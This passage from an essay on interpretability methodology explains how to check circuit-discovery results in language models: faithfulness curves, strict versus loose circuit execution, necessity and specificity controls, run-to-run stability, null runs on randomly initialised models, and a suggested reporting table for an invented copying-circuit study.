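Researchers can also make a circuit look better by choosing the size at which they report its faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two scores from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is larger for circuits that depart from the full model's performance in either direction. A circuit that leaves out heads working against the right answer can have a faithfulness above 1, which improves the first score and worsens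 the second. Researchers who search for a circuit with one of these goals and report the score for the other should say so.

The private set can't reveal a shared quantity, because nearly all the scoring relies on patching. Attribution and edge-optimisation methods did best on the benchmark, but they estimate or optimise something close to what it measures. They may well be the best methods anyway. One part of the benchmark avoids this problem by checking whether a method ranks the true edges above the others in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

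New prompts of a different kind can be a harder test than new prompts from the same template. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an EAP circuit found in GPT-2 on IOI sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The circuit was therefore poor even before the prompts changed. A reviewer needs both scores to tell whether a circuit fails to generalise or was already poor on the original kind of prompt.

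### How many candidates entered and left

Khadka reports that the first stage, a gradient-based ranking, cuts about 32,000 edges to 3,000. The trained policy then reduces those to between 480 and 1,175 on seven behaviours it was not trained on. The ranking therefore removes far more edges than the policy does, and the policy can't recover an edge that the ranking dropped. Khadka names this as the method's main limitation.

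The success rate applies only to behaviours for which the first stage was already known to work. Khadka left out induction, a well-studied form of copying, because the candidate set would have needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit. Khadka had a legitimate reason, since the policy can't search a set much larger than the 3,000 edges used. That was the smallest number that allowed a faithfulness of 0.9 on every remaining behaviour.

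Even the size of a circuit can be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compare two methods of running a circuit. The strict method keeps only the selected edges. The looser method, which they say most studies use, keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if any of them was selected. The looser method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A paper that lists the selected edges but scores the looser version reports the size of one circuit and the performance of another. The difference in size can be large. When Geng and colleagues converted a known circuit into a form their software could run, they had to keep all the outgoing edges of its nodes to preserve what it computed, which increased the edge count from the 30 listed to 587.

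### Whether a null component could have failed

Khadka noticed that testing faithfulness alone could reject almost nothing after the first stage, because the 3,000 candidates were already so faithful together that any large enough subset reached the target. A policy trained from scratch on a new behaviour and one that started from the pretrained policy both reached it within a few tens of rounds, so Khadka compared the sizes of their circuits instead. The policy trained from scratch still had larger circuits after more than twice as much training, with a median size ratio of 1.65.

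A policy might also exploit its reward without finding a real mechanism, so Khadka added three checks. The results below are for the seven new behaviours.

| Check | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the circuit from the full model and measure the faithfulness of what is left | Between −0.05 and 0.04 |
| Specificity | Replace the circuit with a random one of equal size | 0.00 for all seven |
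| Recovery | Look for the components that earlier researchers had named | 42 of 44, across six behaviours |

The necessity check can show that a circuit is unnecessary because other edges can produce the same behaviour. It needs a control, because removing several hundred important edges might destroy the behaviour whichever ones they were. A reviewer would therefore want to see the effect of removing an equally large set of other high-ranking edges.

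The specificity check can detect when a faithfulness score depends only on the number of edges. But a random 2% of GPT-2 small's edges will rarely carry the relevant information from the prompt to the output, so almost any sensible method would beat that random control, including one that had found only the model's general-purpose connections.

Other studies have used harder comparisons. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares its circuits with much larger random ones. Its IOI circuit used 0.4% of the model's nodes and was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the nodes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 20 edges ranked highest by EAP-IG with sets of 20 drawn from ranks 21 to 200. In every model tested, removing the top 20 did more damage than removing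 any of 100 such sets. This comparison is much fairer because the controls are also important edges, although it still tests an estimate of patching effects against the actual effects.

The recovery check is the only one of Khadka's three that doesn't use faithfulness. Whether 42 out of 44 is impressive depends on what counts as recovery. One of the circuits has 628 edges, an average of about eight at each of the graph's 158 nodes. If a head counts as recovered whenever the circuit contains any of its edges, a random circuit of that size would recover nearly every head in the model. To interpret the figure, a reviewer needs to know what share of the unnamed heads the circuits also contain.

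Published circuits are also an imperfect standard for checking results. Makou and colleagues note that researchers found the early ones by ablating and patching components, so agreement with them is not fully independent of patching. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found weak support for some published descriptions. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", but it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of the cases tested. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues also warn that a language model acting as the researcher may have memorised the published answer. This concern doesn't apply to Khadka's policy, which was not trained on papers.

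### Rerunning discovery without the suspect descriptor

For a patching-based pipeline, the most direct version of this test is to look for the components without patching, for example by their attention patterns, and see whether the same ones appear. Khadka could not drop the attribution scores, because the policy can't search all 32,000 edges. The next best test was to check whether the policy had only reproduced the ranking it started from.

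The policy had not simply kept the highest-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would be missing from a circuit of the same size made of the top-scoring edges, compared with 63% to 85% for a random choice from the 3,000. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful as the top-scoring one on nine of ten behaviours. Deleting the lower-ranked edges from the policy's circuit made it less faithful, also on nine of ten.

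This is good evidence that the second stage does something the first does not, but weaker evidence that it finds better mechanisms, because Khadka compared the two circuits on faithfulness, which only the policy was trained to achieve.

If a rerun produces a different list, the reviewer needs to know how much the list normally varies between runs that differ only in unimportant ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer changed. EAP's circuits changed when the researchers used different names in the IOI prompts. Other pipelines are more stable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, three runs with different random seeds and discovery prompts produced circuits that shared between 80% and 100% of their combined edges.

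Suppose two ordinary runs of a pipeline share half their edges. If removing the suspect descriptor gives a circuit that shares 45% of its edges with the original, the descriptor probably made little difference. If ordinary runs shared 90% of their edges, the same 45% would suggest that the descriptor had a large effect on the result.

A change in a circuit's edges doesn't always mean a change in the mechanism, either. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different edges, but each circuit worked about as well on the other tokens as on those used to extract it. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

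As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The method found the difference in all six.

### Running the whole pipeline on null inputs

The last question is inspired by a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. They ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of locations tested, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

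*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends doing the equivalent with neural networks. In its example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights and looked for signs of sentiment in its activations. They found correlations with p-values below 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, but the classifier's success has a different cause. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a classifier can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. Its success is real, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment.

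A reviewer can choose among several null inputs that test different claims. Shuffling the labels, as in the genomics check, leaves the trained model intact. Randomising all the weights removes everything the model learned. Randomising a single block of layers, or using an early training checkpoint, removes only part of what it learned.

*What Would Falsify It?* tests a direction in a model's activations that seems to affect its answers against two nulls. One shuffles the answer labels and refits the direction, to see what the fitting procedure produces by itself. The other uses random directions with the same statistics as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have had the effect.

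A null run can also fail for an irrelevant reason, which makes the real result look better than it is. In that study, the fitting procedure compares pairs of answer options, so it needs enough links between them. The researchers checked 200 shuffles for each fold of their data and found that the options were always better connected under the shuffled labels than under the real labels, so a lack of links did not put the null at a disadvantage.

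For circuit discovery, a randomly initialised model needs a suitable definition of faithfulness. The model can't do the task, so the full model and the empty circuit will have nearly the same average logit difference. The ratio that Mueller and colleagues use would then divide by a number close to zero and could take almost any value. Khadka's version avoids this by comparing whole output distributions:

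*f* = 1 − (distance from full model to circuit) / (distance from full model to empty circuit)

If the pipeline finds equally small circuits with equally high scores in random models, a high score is not a sign of a learned mechanism. The circuits might still accurately describe how signals pass through those models, so the result would not refute the narrow claim that a circuit reproduces an output.

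The rerun has to include every choice that shaped the original result, such as thresholds and the selection of the best of several circuits. This often takes a manageable amount of compute. As with random control sets, 20 null runs are enough for a p-value just under 0.05. Khadka's trained policy uses about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, so 20 runs would take 50,000, compared with about 600,000 for training the policy. Retraining the policy on each random model would be a more complete test but would take 20 times the compute of the original training.

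Null runs are good at exposing shared data and searches so flexible that they always find something, but they can miss cases where discovery and filtering use the same quantity. For example, a randomly initialised model contains no heads that help with every kind of text, so it can't be used to measure how often the pipeline would mistake such a head for a copying head. Matched controls from the trained model are better for that.

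### A table for the paper

Most of these questions would be easy to answer if each paper included a short table of the study's stages. The entries below describe an invented study of a claimed copying circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Stage | Quantity | Data | Entered → left | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | EAP-IG estimate of each edge's effect | 500 prompts, templates 1–5 | 32,000 → 3,000 edges | Approximates the patching effects used in the next two stages |
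| Pruning | Faithfulness, resampling, selected edges only | Same 500 prompts | 3,000 → 400 edges | Same data as ranking |
| Replication | Faithfulness, as above | 500 new prompts, templates 6–10 | 1 circuit → 1 circuit | Same quantity as pruning, new data |
| Test of the copying claim | Attention to the earlier copy of the word | Same new prompts | 24 heads → 15; matched controls, 24 → 2 | Not used to choose the edges |
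| Null run | All stages up to replication, on 20 randomly initialised models | Same prompts as each original stage | 20 models → 0 circuits that reached the target | Repeats the original choices on purpose |
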